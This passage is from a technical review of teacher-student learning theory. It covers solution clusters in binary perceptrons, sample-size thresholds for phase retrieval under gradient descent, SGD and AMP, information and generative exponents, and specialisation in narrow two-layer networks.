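The same count shows that the teacher has no close neighbours among the students that fit the data. A student that differs from the teacher in a small fraction δ of the weights mislabels a fraction of about 2√δ/π of the inputs, so changing 1 per cent of the weights changes about 6 per cent of the labels. When δ is small, there are too few such students for any to be likely to fit, because their entropy is only of order δ log(1/δ). At α = 1, essentially no other student that fits differs from the teacher in fewer than about 1.7 per cent of its weights. A posterior sample is exchangeable with the teacher, so typical students that fit are also isolated.

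With random labels there is no teacher, so the exchange argument does not apply, and the corresponding proof took much longer. Gong and Li (2026) prove in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that, at every positive α for which solutions exist, all but a vanishing fraction of them are isolated in this way.

Several simple algorithms find students that fit, even though isolation should make training hopeless because an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time gets no sign that it is near a solution. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) list four whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input. One of them, SBPI, processes one example at a time and stores only a few discrete values per weight. When a teacher provides the labels, all four perform well except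 when α is between about 1 and 1.5.

Baldassi and colleagues took students that these algorithms had found for random labels and repeatedly flipped single weights, keeping only flips that preserved the fit. This walk could travel a distance proportional to d. When a teacher supplied the labels, at α = 0.5 and d = 1001, they estimated far more solutions near SBPI's student than near the teacher or a typical solution. The algorithms had evidently found rare, dense clusters of solutions, which an ordinary posterior calculation misses because isolated solutions vastly outnumber those in the clusters.

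A modified replica calculation can detect the clusters by giving each student that fits the training examples a weight of N^y, where N is the number of other such students at a chosen distance. A larger y favours students in crowded neighbourhoods more strongly. Baldassi and colleagues found very dense regions this way. At small distances, the predicted test error closely matched the average test error of SBPI's students over 100 runs at d = 10,001, and was clearly lower than that of a typical solution. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which fails when y is too large, so they used the largest y that gave consistent results.

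There is some proof that efficient algorithms avoid isolated solutions, but only for random labels. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that an algorithm whose output changes little when the data change slightly finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If such an algorithm almost always finds some solution, that solution is almost never isolated. The result cannot hold for teacher-student data at every α, because above 1.493 AMP finds the teacher, which is isolated. For a related model in which the output must stay within a band around zero, Damien Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, calculates that connected solutions exist only below a critical α, and uses that value to mark where local algorithms can easily train the neuron.

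None of this is ordinary gradient descent, which cannot take small steps between −1 and +1. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) does include a gradient-descent scheme among several algorithms designed to find dense regions. Because the algorithms' performance depended only weakly on the number of bits per weight, the paper conjectures that similar reasoning applies to conventional networks.

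### How close a cluster's centre comes to the Bayesian average

Students in a dense cluster generalise better than typical ones, possibly because they lie near the middle of many solutions and so resemble their average. As before, the posterior-mean weights give the Bayes-optimal classifier, but here they are generally not ±1. Rounding each weight to the nearer of +1 and −1 gives the best binary student, because it maximises the expected overlap with the teacher. At α = 1 this student's error is 26 per cent, against 23 for the posterior mean and 31 for a typical solution. Even a perfectly central binary student would therefore close only about two thirds of the gap between the typical and Bayes-optimal errors.

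Baldassi and colleagues' calculation partly supports this explanation. As they increase the distance at which they count neighbours, the error of the student with the most neighbours falls steadily, then levels off once the neighbours are as numerous as all typical solutions together. At that distance, nearly all the solutions surround the student, much as they would surround their average. Its error is then closer to the Bayesian curve but still above it. SBPI's students match the curve for small distances, which is farther from the Bayesian one.

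Baldassi and colleagues also trained a multilayer network with binary weights on images of handwritten digits. They then randomly changed the trained weights while keeping the network's fit to the training set, and its test error rose. One would expect this if training had ended near the centre of a cluster, though they did not compare the network with a Bayesian average.

### Students that make some training errors

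The dense clusters break up before the jump at 1.249. Malatesta and colleagues calculate when this happens by counting groups of students that fit the data and have a given overlap with one another. Above α ≈ 1.154, no such groups exist for a range of overlaps, and this "overlap gap" obstructs stable algorithms. Other students that fit the data remain until 1.249, but only as isolated points. The value 1.154 is a replica estimate and probably somewhat too high, because the approximation gives impossible results for large groups.

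Malatesta and colleagues then stop requiring a perfect fit. They give each student a probability proportional to exp(−β × number of training errors), where 1/β is the temperature. At zero temperature, only students that fit the training data perfectly have nonzero probability. At higher temperatures, students with more errors become likely.

Typical students remain isolated at every finite temperature, because the probability changes abruptly when an example crosses the decision boundary. A penalty that grows continuously with the size of the violation, for instance in proportion to it, removes the isolation at any positive temperature. Dense regions of students that make training errors also exist beyond α = 1.154, and they extend to larger α as more errors are allowed.

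To see whether such students generalise, Malatesta and colleagues set α = 1.3, inside the hard phase. They compare three errors, which depend on two overlaps: r between a student and the teacher, and q between two independently drawn students. A typical student has error arccos(r)/π. The average of many students has inner product r with the teacher, per weight, and squared length q, so the cosine of its angle with the teacher is r/√q and its error is

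(1/π) arccos(r/√q).

Since q is at most 1, the average never has a higher error than a typical student. At zero temperature r = q, so the average's error is arccos(√q)/π, as in the last section. At positive temperature the two overlaps differ, because the students are sampled as if the labels could contain errors, and the teacher's labels contain none. Malatesta and colleagues call the formula the Bayesian generalisation error, but at α = 1.3 it does not give the Bayes-optimal error, which is zero.

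The third error is that of a student from a small group whose members must have a fixed overlap, which favours dense regions. This error is lowest at an intermediate overlap, because members too far apart share no region, while those too close together approach the case of an isolated student. At the best overlap, the error is well below that of a typical student and rises only gradually with temperature.

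At zero temperature and α = 1.3, however, all these dense-group results have negative entropy. Negative entropy corresponds to fewer than one student, so no such students exist. The positive result applies only at temperatures high enough for the entropy to be positive, where students make some training errors.

In simulations, a modified AMP finds such students. At each step it adds part of the previous estimate to the new one, which gradually pushes every weight towards +1 or −1. Malatesta and colleagues report that it finds students that generalise well throughout the hard phase. But if Barbier and colleagues are right that no efficient algorithm beats AMP here, any binary student found efficiently at α = 1.3 must have an error of at least about 20 per cent (see the table above).

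### Which equations describe the students

The metastable solution predicts AMP's performance exactly. At α = 1.3 it gives q ≈ 0.73 and an error of 18 per cent, while the optimal solution of the same equations gives zero error. The metastable solution also has negative entropy, so it does not describe any population of students that fit the data. This does not affect the prediction for AMP, because AMP's real-valued estimate need not fit every label. Barbier and colleagues listed the exact prediction of AMP's error as a claim, not a theorem, because the published proof omitted some steps, but they believed it to be correct.

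For algorithms that output binary students, the evidence is weaker. The close match between SBPI and the dense-cluster calculation comes from simulations below the hard phase. No one derives the calculation's settings (the distance and the exponent y, or the size and overlap of the group) from the algorithm. At small distances the curve barely depends on the distance, which makes the match with SBPI more convincing. The choice of settings matters more in the hard phase, where Malatesta and colleagues use groups of three with overlap 0.98 in one comparison and 0.9 in another. Without a rule that derives these settings from the training procedure, the calculation can show that good students exist but cannot predict which one an algorithm will find.

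## Phase retrieval and other single-direction targets: gradient descent has its own thresholds

The next teacher is again a single neuron, but it outputs the square of the weighted sum:

y = (w*·x)².

The teacher's weights are real numbers again, so gradient descent can train a student of the same form. The vector w* has a random direction and length 1, the inputs are Gaussian, the labels have no noise, and α is n/d. Engineers call recovering w* from such labels phase retrieval, because detectors in optics and acoustics often record a signal's intensity but not its phase (or, for real numbers, its sign). Since w* and −w* produce the same labels, a student can recover the teacher only up to sign, so "overlap" here means the absolute value of the overlap.

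*Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) lists three thresholds for this model. Below α = 1/2, no student does better than a random guess. Above α = 1, the labels determine the teacher. AMP recovers the teacher exactly from α ≈ 1.13.

The first threshold follows from the Bayesian equations for the perceptron with Gaussian weights, q = q̂/(1 + q̂) and q̂ = αI(q). In that perceptron, even the first label gives some evidence about the direction of w*, but in phase retrieval the symmetry between w* and −w* makes I(0) = 0. For small overlaps, I(q) is about 2q, where the 2 is the variance of z² for a standard normal z. One round of the equations multiplies a small overlap by about 2α, so the overlap grows only if α is above 1/2.

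The second threshold comes from counting equations. Each label gives w*·x = ±√y with an unknown sign. With d examples, every choice of signs gives d linear equations with an exact solution, so about 2^d weight vectors fit. One more example rules out all of them except w* and −w*. Above α = 1, only the teacher, up to sign, minimizes the training loss, so a student with nonzero test error has not reached the global minimum.

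### A lattice method and the word "hard"

The range between 1 and 1.13 looks like a hard phase, yet an efficient algorithm succeeds there. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are computable numbers c_i for which the sum of c_i x_i is zero. Taking the inner product with w* gives

Σ c_i s_i √y_i = 0,

where the s_i are the missing signs. The task is now to find a combination of known real numbers, with coefficients ±1, that adds up to zero. Lattice reduction, a standard method for finding small whole-number relations among real numbers, can do this in polynomial time if the numbers are precise enough. The required number of digits grows with d, so even very slight noise in the labels destroys the relation.

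*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) reports that lattice-reduction methods reach the information-theoretic threshold without noise, and that researchers still conjecture a computational-statistical gap with noise. "Hard" in this model therefore means hard for noise-tolerant methods such as AMP. AMP is still a sensible benchmark for gradient descent, which does nothing like lattice reduction, but gradient descent needs several times as much data as AMP.

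### Full-batch gradient descent stalls on a plateau

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues trained the student on the loss

½ Σ ( (w·x)² − (w*·x)² )²,

from a random start, with the length of w fixed and every example used in every step. In dimensions up to 8,192, a large fraction of runs had found the teacher by α ≈ 7. In runs at d = 16,384, the student failed at α = 6, sometimes succeeded at α = 12 and succeeded quickly at 18 and 24. The threshold may therefore move upwards with the dimension, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues leave open where it ends up.

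When a run fails, the training loss falls to a plateau and stays there for a long time, at the level gradient descent reaches on shuffled labels, where there is no teacher to find. Whether the student escapes depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The loss curves downwards along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. With too little data, none of these eigenvectors points towards the teacher on the plateau. With enough data, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and becomes negative, and its eigenvector has a positive overlap with w*. Gradient descent then follows this direction to the teacher. In a run with d = 2,048 and α = 10, the eigenvalue separated at about step 1,210, just as the loss reached the plateau.

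To predict the threshold, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues applied the replica method to the plateau states, at zero temperature and without assuming replica symmetry. The calculation identifies a plausible mechanism, but the threshold it gives, α ≈ 13.8, is about twice what most of the simulations needed.

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, get much closer by following gradient descent itself. Their student is one neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth version of ReLU, trained with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. They prove that no fixed number of steps gives the student a nonvanishing overlap with the teacher as d grows. During these steps the student partly overfits the training data, which changes the Hessian. Their equations describe this change exactly and predict a useful negative direction from α ≈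 6.0. This prediction agrees with simulations for d between 1,000 and 4,000, where a run counts as a success if the overlap exceeds 1/2. The proof covers the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. The simulations also support the hypothesis that gradient descent then follows the negative direction, over a time that grows like log d, but this is not proved.

The comparison with the optimum is instructive because the best known method for getting a positive overlap has nearly the same form as the Hessian. A spectral method computes the matrix

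(1/n) Σ T(y_i) x_i x_iᵀ

and takes an extreme eigenvector as its estimate of w*. With the best choice of the function T, it works from α = 1/2. The Hessian is also a weighted sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ, but its weights depend on the loss, the activation function and the student's current output. Gradient descent in effect runs a spectral method with badly chosen weights, and needs 12 times as much data. When Montanari and Wang started the student from the best spectral estimate instead of a random vector, it needed about a fifth of the data that the random start required. They also show that the threshold depends on the step size.

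The two stages of training produce delayed generalisation, often called grokking. In a run at α = 17.5, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. The overlap rose only later, and the test loss then fell to the level of the training loss. Both losses levelled off above zero because a single GeLU neuron cannot represent the square function.

### Random batches help the student escape

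*Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes* (Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová, 2021) compares full-batch gradient descent on this loss with two versions of SGD that reuse the training set. Ordinary SGD draws a new random half of the examples at each step. "Persistent" SGD also uses about half at a time, but keeps each example in or out of the batch for a while. At α = 3 and d = 1,000, with all three methods started from an artificial overlap of 0.2 with the teacher, full-batch gradient descent recovered the teacher in 9 per cent of runs, ordinary SGD in 30 per cent and persistent SGD in 99 per cent.

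From a random start at α = 2.5, persistent SGD recovered the teacher in dimensions up to d = 2,500, while full-batch gradient descent remained stuck. This value of α is more than twice AMP's threshold but well below full-batch gradient descent's threshold of 6 or 7. Mignacco and colleagues did not locate the threshold for SGD, and their results may not hold as d grows.

The advantage probably arises because random batches keep the weights moving on the plateau but add no noise when the student matches the teacher. At that point every example has zero loss, so every batch has zero gradient. Adding random noise of fixed, intermediate strength also helps, but the noise has to be reduced before the student can settle.

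These experiments also show why AMP's equations don't carry over to gradient descent. AMP's next overlap depends only on its current one. But at α = 2, all gradient-descent runs that started at overlap 0.8 soon found the teacher, while some that started lower and climbed to 0.8 then got stuck. The dynamical mean-field theory of Mignacco and colleagues therefore tracks correlations between the student's states at all pairs of times. It closely matches their simulations of warm starts.

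### Why one-pass SGD starts slowly

SGD can also mean a one-pass, or online, procedure in which the student uses each example for one update and then discards it, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how much data online SGD needs for a general teacher y = f(w*·x) when the student knows f and minimises the squared loss.

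Their answer depends on the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal. After the constant, the first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Any reasonable f is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, and the information exponent, p, is the lowest degree among the non-constant terms with nonzero weight. ReLU and the sigmoid have p = 1, while z² and |z| have p = 2. The polynomial z³ − 3z has p = 3, but z³ has p = 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, which includes a linear term.

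Let r be the overlap of student and teacher. The degree-j terms of the two networks have a correlation proportional to r^j, so near r = 0 the expected loss is a constant minus a multiple of r^p, and its slope is proportional to r^(p−1). The sample size, up to constant factors, then follows in four steps.

1. Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d, so this is where r starts.
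2. An update with step size η raises r by about η r^(p−1) on average.
3. The gradient on one example has length about √d and points almost entirely in directions unrelated to the teacher. Rescaling the weights to length 1 after the update therefore shrinks r by a fraction of about η²d. At the start, the gain exceeds this loss only if η is below r^(p−2)/d, which is d^(−p/2).
4. If p is at least 3, growth at the rate η r^(p−1) takes about 1/(η r^(p−2)) steps from the starting value of r. This is d^(p/2) × d^((p−2)/2) = d^(p−1).

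For p = 2, the gain is proportional to r, so r grows exponentially. It has to grow by a factor of √d with steps of size about 1/d, which takes on the order of d log d examples. For p = 1, the gain does not vanish at r = 0, so on the order of d examples are enough. Ben Arous and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors for small enough step sizes.

For the target z³ − 3z at d = 1,000, the overlap starts near 0.03 and the step size can be at most about 0.00003, so the student needs about a million examples, or 1,000 per weight. About half of them are needed to raise the overlap from 0.03 to 0.06. The corresponding scale for phase retrieval, d log d, is about 6,900 examples. Once the overlap is no longer tiny, order d further examples are enough, whatever the exponent. In simulations at d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 30,000 examples per weight for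 z³ − 3z from random starts, but only 500 per weight from starts with overlap 0.5.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) finds that ordinary one-pass SGD needs roughly d^(p−1) steps when p is at least 2, even without the restriction to small steps and fixed-length weights. Those restrictions therefore don't seem to cause the slow start.

### Labels contain more than the squared loss uses

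The need for a million examples comes from the algorithm, not the data. If z³ − 3z is above 2, then z must be above 2, so a learner could average the inputs whose labels exceed 2 and get a vector pointing roughly towards w* after order d examples. One-pass SGD on the squared loss cannot do this, because the label appears in its gradient only multiplied by a function of the student's output. The student therefore learns about the teacher only through correlations with y itself, and the average of y·z is zero for this target. Cubing the labels first would give a nonzero correlation, since the average of y³·z is 324.

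Damian and colleagues therefore define a second exponent, the generative exponent p*, as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is 1 for z³ − 3z, because cubing the label makes it correlate with z, and at most 2 for every polynomial. Phase retrieval has p* = 2, because any function of z² is symmetric in z and so has no correlation with z.

Using the same example twice transforms the label automatically. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with a single neuron σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0. If we keep only the part of the gradient that contains the label, the first step moves the weights by ησ′(0)y x. On the same example, the neuron's input is now ησ′(0)‖x‖²y, which is proportional to the label. The second step therefore adds

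η y σ′( ησ′(0)‖x‖² y ) x,

and this contains a nonlinear function of y. Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size near 1/d makes the nonlinearity matter. On a fresh example, the neuron's input would be almost unrelated to the new label, and the second step would again contain little more than y itself.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, tested the effect with a ReLU student, d = 5,000 and batches of 3d examples. On z³ − 3z, two steps on the same batch gave a clearly positive overlap, while a student given a new batch at every step learned nothing, although it saw more data. Lee and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on the same target. When the network reused its training set, it reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass training failed to find the direction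 even with more than d² examples.

Lee and colleagues also prove that SGD with reused batches learns any polynomial of one direction from order d examples, up to logarithms, and that in general about d^(p*−1) examples suffice. The theorem applies to a purpose-built version of SGD that trains the first layer before the second and uses specially chosen activation functions, so it does not cover the ReLU network in their experiment. The theorem does refute an earlier conjecture that SGD on the squared loss always needs at least about d^(p/2) examples.

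SGD can also escape the information exponent without reusing examples. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) recounts an earlier result that one-pass SGD can do this with a different loss. If the derivative of the loss is nonlinear in the label, even the first gradient contains a transformed label. The paper adds a third method, which keeps the squared loss and uses each example once. It updates the second layer first, with a large learning rate, and then the first layer. The new second-layer weight contains the label y, so the first layer's gradient contains y².

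Their main result is that the required sample size depends on the learning rate η of the first step. In the two-step calculation, the term with y^k has a factor of (ηd)^(k−1). If η is much smaller than 1/d, these terms are too small to help, and reusing a batch needs as much data as one-pass SGD. As η grows, the required sample size falls from d^(p−1) to d^(p*−1). Two runs of "SGD on reused batches" can thus have different scaling exponents on the same data.

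The behavior of full-batch training in infinitesimally small steps is less clear. Dandi and colleagues expected it to have the same advantage because it continually reuses every example. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best guarantees known for it still depend on the information exponent, although better ones may exist.

### Symmetric targets and the last logarithm

None of these label transformations removes the slow start in phase retrieval. Dandi and colleagues prove that, for symmetric targets, no fixed number of steps on the order of d examples produces a nonvanishing overlap. Their student failed on the fourth Hermite polynomial with and without reuse, so any advantage of reuse for these targets must come from longer training.

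Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, prove that there is such an advantage, but that it depends on details of the model. They first minimise the correlation loss, the negative average of label times output, with weights of length 1. For the plain square, gradient descent then converges to the top eigenvector of

A = (2/n) Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ.

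On average, A has eigenvalue 6 in the teacher's direction and 2 in all others. But a single example with label y contributes an eigenvalue of about 2yd/n, and the largest of n labels is about 2 log n. If n is far below d log d, the eigenvalue from the example with the largest label exceeds the teacher's. The student then ends up with an overlap near zero, and full-batch training does no better than one-pass SGD.

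If both teacher and student cap their outputs at a constant M, extreme labels disappear. Kovačević and colleagues prove that full-batch training then finds the teacher's direction from order d examples, while one-pass SGD with small steps still needs d log d. With the squared loss and a very small starting vector, full-batch gradient descent recovers the capped teacher exactly in order log d steps. The sample size is M⁴d times an unspecified constant, so the result matches the optimal dependence on d but doesn't give a threshold that can be compared with 1 or 1.13.

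The logarithm is also hard to see in experiments because it grows slowly, from 6.9 at d = 1,000 to 9.7 at d = 16,000. In simulations over this range, it is easy to mistake a requirement of d log d for a fixed threshold between 7d and 10d, which is one reason to prefer the proofs here.

### How close training can come to the limit

The table gives the scaling laws for two targets. The last two columns evaluate each law at d = 1,000 and ignore constant factors, so they can be used to compare scales but not to predict actual sample sizes. Smoothing means averaging the loss over nearby weights, which strengthens the pull when the overlap is near zero.

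| Procedure | Examples needed | z², d = 1,000 | z³ − 3z, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One-pass SGD, squared loss | d^(p−1), or d log d if p = 2 | 6,900 | 1,000,000 |
| One-pass SGD, smoothed loss | d^(p/2) | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| SGD with reused batches and large enough steps | d, up to logarithms | 1,000 × logs | 1,000 × logs |

The last row shows that gradient training of a network can match the optimal scaling for polynomials, up to logarithmic factors. Montanari and Wang cite a similar result for several hidden directions, *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025). Matching the optimal scaling still leaves room for constant-factor differences, such as the one between 1.13 and 6 in phase retrieval.

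For some targets, even the scaling is worse than the information-theoretic limit. Damian and colleagues construct smooth functions with any generative exponent p*. Exhaustive search needs only order d examples to learn them, but they prove that a broad class of efficient methods based on noisy averages over the data needs at least d^(p*/2) when p* is above 2. They also give an algorithm that achieves this rate. With p* = 4, the rate is d², while the guarantee for SGD with reused batches is d³. Tsiolis and colleagues report that perturbing the weights during training and averaging the results can close this gap. Without such changes, one-pass SGD can fall short of even weaker benchmarks. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) notes that it needs d^(p−1) examples, which is worse than the d^(p/2) lower bound for methods that use only correlations with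 the raw label.

A low generative exponent doesn't guarantee a small gap either. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that strong label noise can open a large gap for symmetric targets, even when the generative exponent is 2. The noiseless thresholds for phase retrieval may therefore make learning from noisy data look easier than it is.

The Bayes-optimal error depends only on the teacher, the noise and the number of examples. The trained student's error also depends on the loss, the step size, the starting point and whether training reuses the data. Each of these four choices can change a threshold or an exponent in these models, so one has to specify all of them when saying whether SGD reaches the optimum on a given target.

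## Narrow two-layer networks: one theory for posterior sampling and for gradient descent

The teacher now has k hidden neurons, with k much smaller than d, so there are several directions to learn instead of one. Its output is

f(x; W*) = g(w₁*·x) + … + g(w_k*·x),

where g is the activation function and the weights are scaled so that each sum w_j*·x has variance 1. In classification, the label is the sign of this output. All readout weights equal 1 and, unless stated otherwise, the student knows them, so it has to learn only the kd weights of the first layer. Physicists call this network a committee machine, because the hidden neurons vote with equal weight. For k = 2, the sampling ratio below is n/d. For larger k it is n/(kd), the number of examples per weight.

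### Why hidden neurons separate only with enough data

The linear part of the teacher's output is proportional to

(w₁* + … + w_k*)·x,

which contains the teacher's weight vectors only through their sum. The sum has d unknown components, so a number of examples of order d can determine it. The individual vectors have kd components and affect only the higher-degree parts of the output. With few examples, the posterior therefore identifies the sum but not how it divides among the neurons, and every student neuron has the same small overlap with every teacher neuron.

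With more examples, a different, specialised solution becomes more probable, in which each student neuron overlaps strongly with one teacher neuron and only a little with the rest. The pairing is arbitrary because swapping two hidden neurons does not change the output. If g is linear, the output depends only on the sum, and no amount of data leads to specialisation.

The change can be gradual or sudden. In *Phase transitions in soft–committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998) found a continuous transition at a critical training-set size for two hidden neurons with a smooth activation. Their calculation is exact at high training temperature, where training adds a lot of noise.

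### What the labels allow and what AMP finds

*The committee machine* studies classification with g = sign. It proves the replica formula for any fixed k, under one technical assumption, and derives a version of AMP for the same model. The table compares the two.

| Teacher | Bayes-optimal learner | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2, Gaussian weights | specialises at n/d ≈ 2.04 | specialises at the same point |
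| k = 2, weights ±1 | zero error from n/d ≈ 1.54 | specialises at 1.58, zero error from 1.99 |
| Large k, Gaussian weights | specialises at n/(kd) ≈ 7.65 | does not specialise at any fixed n/(kd) |

The gap is absent or small with two neurons but very large with many. In the latter case, the specialised solution first appears at 7.17 examples per weight and becomes the most probable at 7.65, where the optimal error drops abruptly. AMP stays at the unspecialised solution, which remains stable however large the number of examples per weight becomes. According to the replica formula, AMP needs at least on the order of k²d examples, or k per weight, to reach the optimum. *The committee machine* presents this as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm succeeds with fewer.

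AMP's error in this range levels off at about 0.28. A student whose weight vectors have the same sum as the teacher's, but are otherwise random, has this error, because its output before the sign is taken has correlation 2/π with the teacher's, and arccos(2/π)/π ≈ 0.28. The plotted error is half the mean squared error of the posterior-mean prediction, which for labels of ±1 equals the error rate of one posterior sample. A majority vote over such students has correlation √(2/π) with the teacher and is wrong on only 21 per cent of inputs. After specialisation, the plotted error falls as 1.25 divided by n/(kd). This is twice the error of a posterior sample in the perceptron, which falls as 0.625/α.

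Gradient descent cannot train these networks directly, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. A comparison with ordinary training needs a smoother activation and a theory of students that minimise a loss.

### The same calculation for sampled and trained students

Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, provide such a theory. They give each set of student weights W a probability proportional to

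exp(−β L(W)), with L(W) = (sum of training losses) + (λ/2)‖W‖².

As before, large β gives ERM. For regression with half the squared error as the loss, the distribution is also the correct posterior if the teacher's weights are Gaussian with variance 1, the label noise has variance 1/β, and λ = 1/β. One calculation therefore covers both posterior sampling and ERM.

The calculation uses the replica method with d going to infinity first and k large afterwards. It tracks the overlaps of a student's neurons with the teacher's, with those of another student sampled for the same data, and with one another. Nwemadji and colleagues assume replica symmetry and one common value for all matched pairs of neurons and another for all unmatched pairs. The equations then have up to three solutions:

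- In the permutation-symmetric solution, a student's neurons match neither the teacher's neurons nor those of another student.
- In the specialised solution, they match the teacher's.
- In the memorisation solution, they match those of another student but not the teacher's.

The solution with the highest free entropy (the average of log Z per weight) describes typical students, and the others can be metastable. For a squared activation with k = 10, β = 10 and λ = 0.1, only the permutation-symmetric solution exists up to about 0.7 examples per weight. Above that ratio, the specialised solution has the highest free entropy.

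### Langevin dynamics and gradient descent from a random start

To test the theory, Nwemadji and colleagues trained students with k = 10 and d = 500, so 5,000 weights, on noiseless regression. They used ReLU and Erf, an S-shaped function. Their main algorithm was Langevin dynamics, which repeats the update

W ← W − η∇L(W) + √(2η/β) × (Gaussian noise).

With small steps and enough time, this samples the distribution above. They ran it both from random weights and from a "planted" start near the teacher, then averaged the error over 500 samples for one training set.

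At β = 10 and λ = 0.1, the measured overlaps and errors agree well with the theory, although the theory assumes large k and the networks have only ten hidden neurons. The ReLU student specialises continuously and the Erf student discontinuously. In the Erf case, runs from the planted start follow the specialised solution as soon as it exists. Runs from random weights reach that solution only with more data than the predicted threshold. Between these two points, specialised students are more probable under the distribution, but Langevin dynamics is too slow to find them within the simulated time.

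For ERM, Nwemadji and colleagues used β = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, and also ran plain full-batch gradient descent. At this low temperature, networks with either activation change discontinuously from memorisation to specialisation. Below the threshold, gradient descent from random weights reaches nearly the error that the theory predicts for typical minimisers of the loss, which are in the memorisation state. Nwemadji and colleagues call this agreement surprising, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to solve this non-convex problem.

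Above the threshold, the theory and gradient descent disagree over a range of sample sizes. Gradient descent reaches the specialised solution only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU (roughly 11,500 examples in these networks) and 2.5 for Erf (roughly 12,500), well after typical minimisers specialise. The Bayes-optimal error is zero from 1 example per weight, or 5,000 examples. The equations do not predict the gradient descent figures. Nwemadji and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is attracted to unusual weight configurations that are too rare to affect the replica calculation, and that explaining the slow sampling may require dropping replica symmetry.

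Some planted runs have an error below the Bayes-optimal curve when data are scarce. This does not contradict the lower bound, which applies to learners that use only the training set. The planted start gives these runs extra information about the teacher.

They also tested classification with the hinge loss. The predicted and measured accuracies agree, but all these runs began near the teacher, so the agreement supports the calculation without showing whether training from scratch would succeed. For ReLU and Erf, the theory predicts that specialisation starts without a jump once n is of order kd. The committee machine's jump at 7.65 is therefore specific to the sign activation and does not occur in all narrow classifiers.

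### Why a typical low-loss student is not the Bayes-optimal predictor

Both errors come from the same kind of replica formula, which makes them easy to confuse. Let T be the mean square of the teacher's noiseless output and S that of a student's output. Let C be the mean product of the teacher's and a student's outputs, and Q the mean product of the outputs of two students sampled for the same data. Then

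error of one student = T + S − 2C,

error of the average of many students = T + Q − 2C.

Under the correct posterior, the teacher is exchangeable with a sampled student, so S = T and C = Q. The errors become 2(T − Q) and T − Q, which differ by the factor of two from the first section. A student trained with some other β and λ need not satisfy either equality. In the memorisation state, two students resemble each other more than they resemble the teacher, which cannot happen under the correct posterior because C = Q there. Averaging such students removes the scatter S − Q but not the errors they share.

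Unlike the Bayes-optimal error, the error of typical minimisers is not a lower bound. A training procedure may do better than they do, for instance by finding a rare region of weights with low test error, as in the binary perceptron. It may also do worse, as gradient descent does just above the specialisation threshold.

Tuning the penalty can bring the curves close together. For Erf networks with k = 10 and label noise of variance 0.0001, Nwemadji and colleagues calculate the best λ at each sample size. With few data, a large λ is best because it keeps the student out of the memorisation state and in the permutation-symmetric state, which is nearly optimal at those sample sizes. Once the Bayes-optimal learner specialises, the best λ drops abruptly to a value small enough for the student to align with the teacher but large enough to avoid memorisation. No fixed λ stays close to the optimum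 at every sample size. The calculation concerns typical minimisers, so gradient descent may get trapped before it reaches the predicted error.

### Differential equations for one-pass SGD

An older theory describes how the weights change during training rather than which weights have low loss. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla solved the dynamics of one-pass SGD for two-layer networks in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. Their solution allows any number of hidden neurons in teacher and student, and it becomes exact as d grows.

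Write u_i for the input to student neuron i, t_j for the input to teacher neuron j, and e for the student's output minus the label. In units where individual weights have variance 1, one SGD step is

w_i ← w_i − (η/√d) e g′(u_i) x.

Taking the inner product with w_j* and dividing by d gives the change in the overlap R_ij between the two neurons, which is −(η/d) e g′(u_i) t_j. Each x is new, so it is independent of the current weights, and all the u_i and t_j are jointly Gaussian with covariances equal to the overlaps. The average change therefore depends only on the overlaps. Since each step changes them by an amount of order 1/d, the random parts largely cancel over d steps. The result is

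dR_ij/dα = −η E[e g′(u_i) t_j], with α = n/d,

and a similar equation for the overlaps among student neurons, which has an extra term proportional to η² that includes the label noise.

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved that the true overlaps stay within a constant times 1/√d of this solution over any fixed range of α. The theorem requires fixed widths and a bounded, smooth activation, so it does not cover ReLU. For S-shaped activations, the error in a single run at d = 784 and k = 4 closely followed the prediction.

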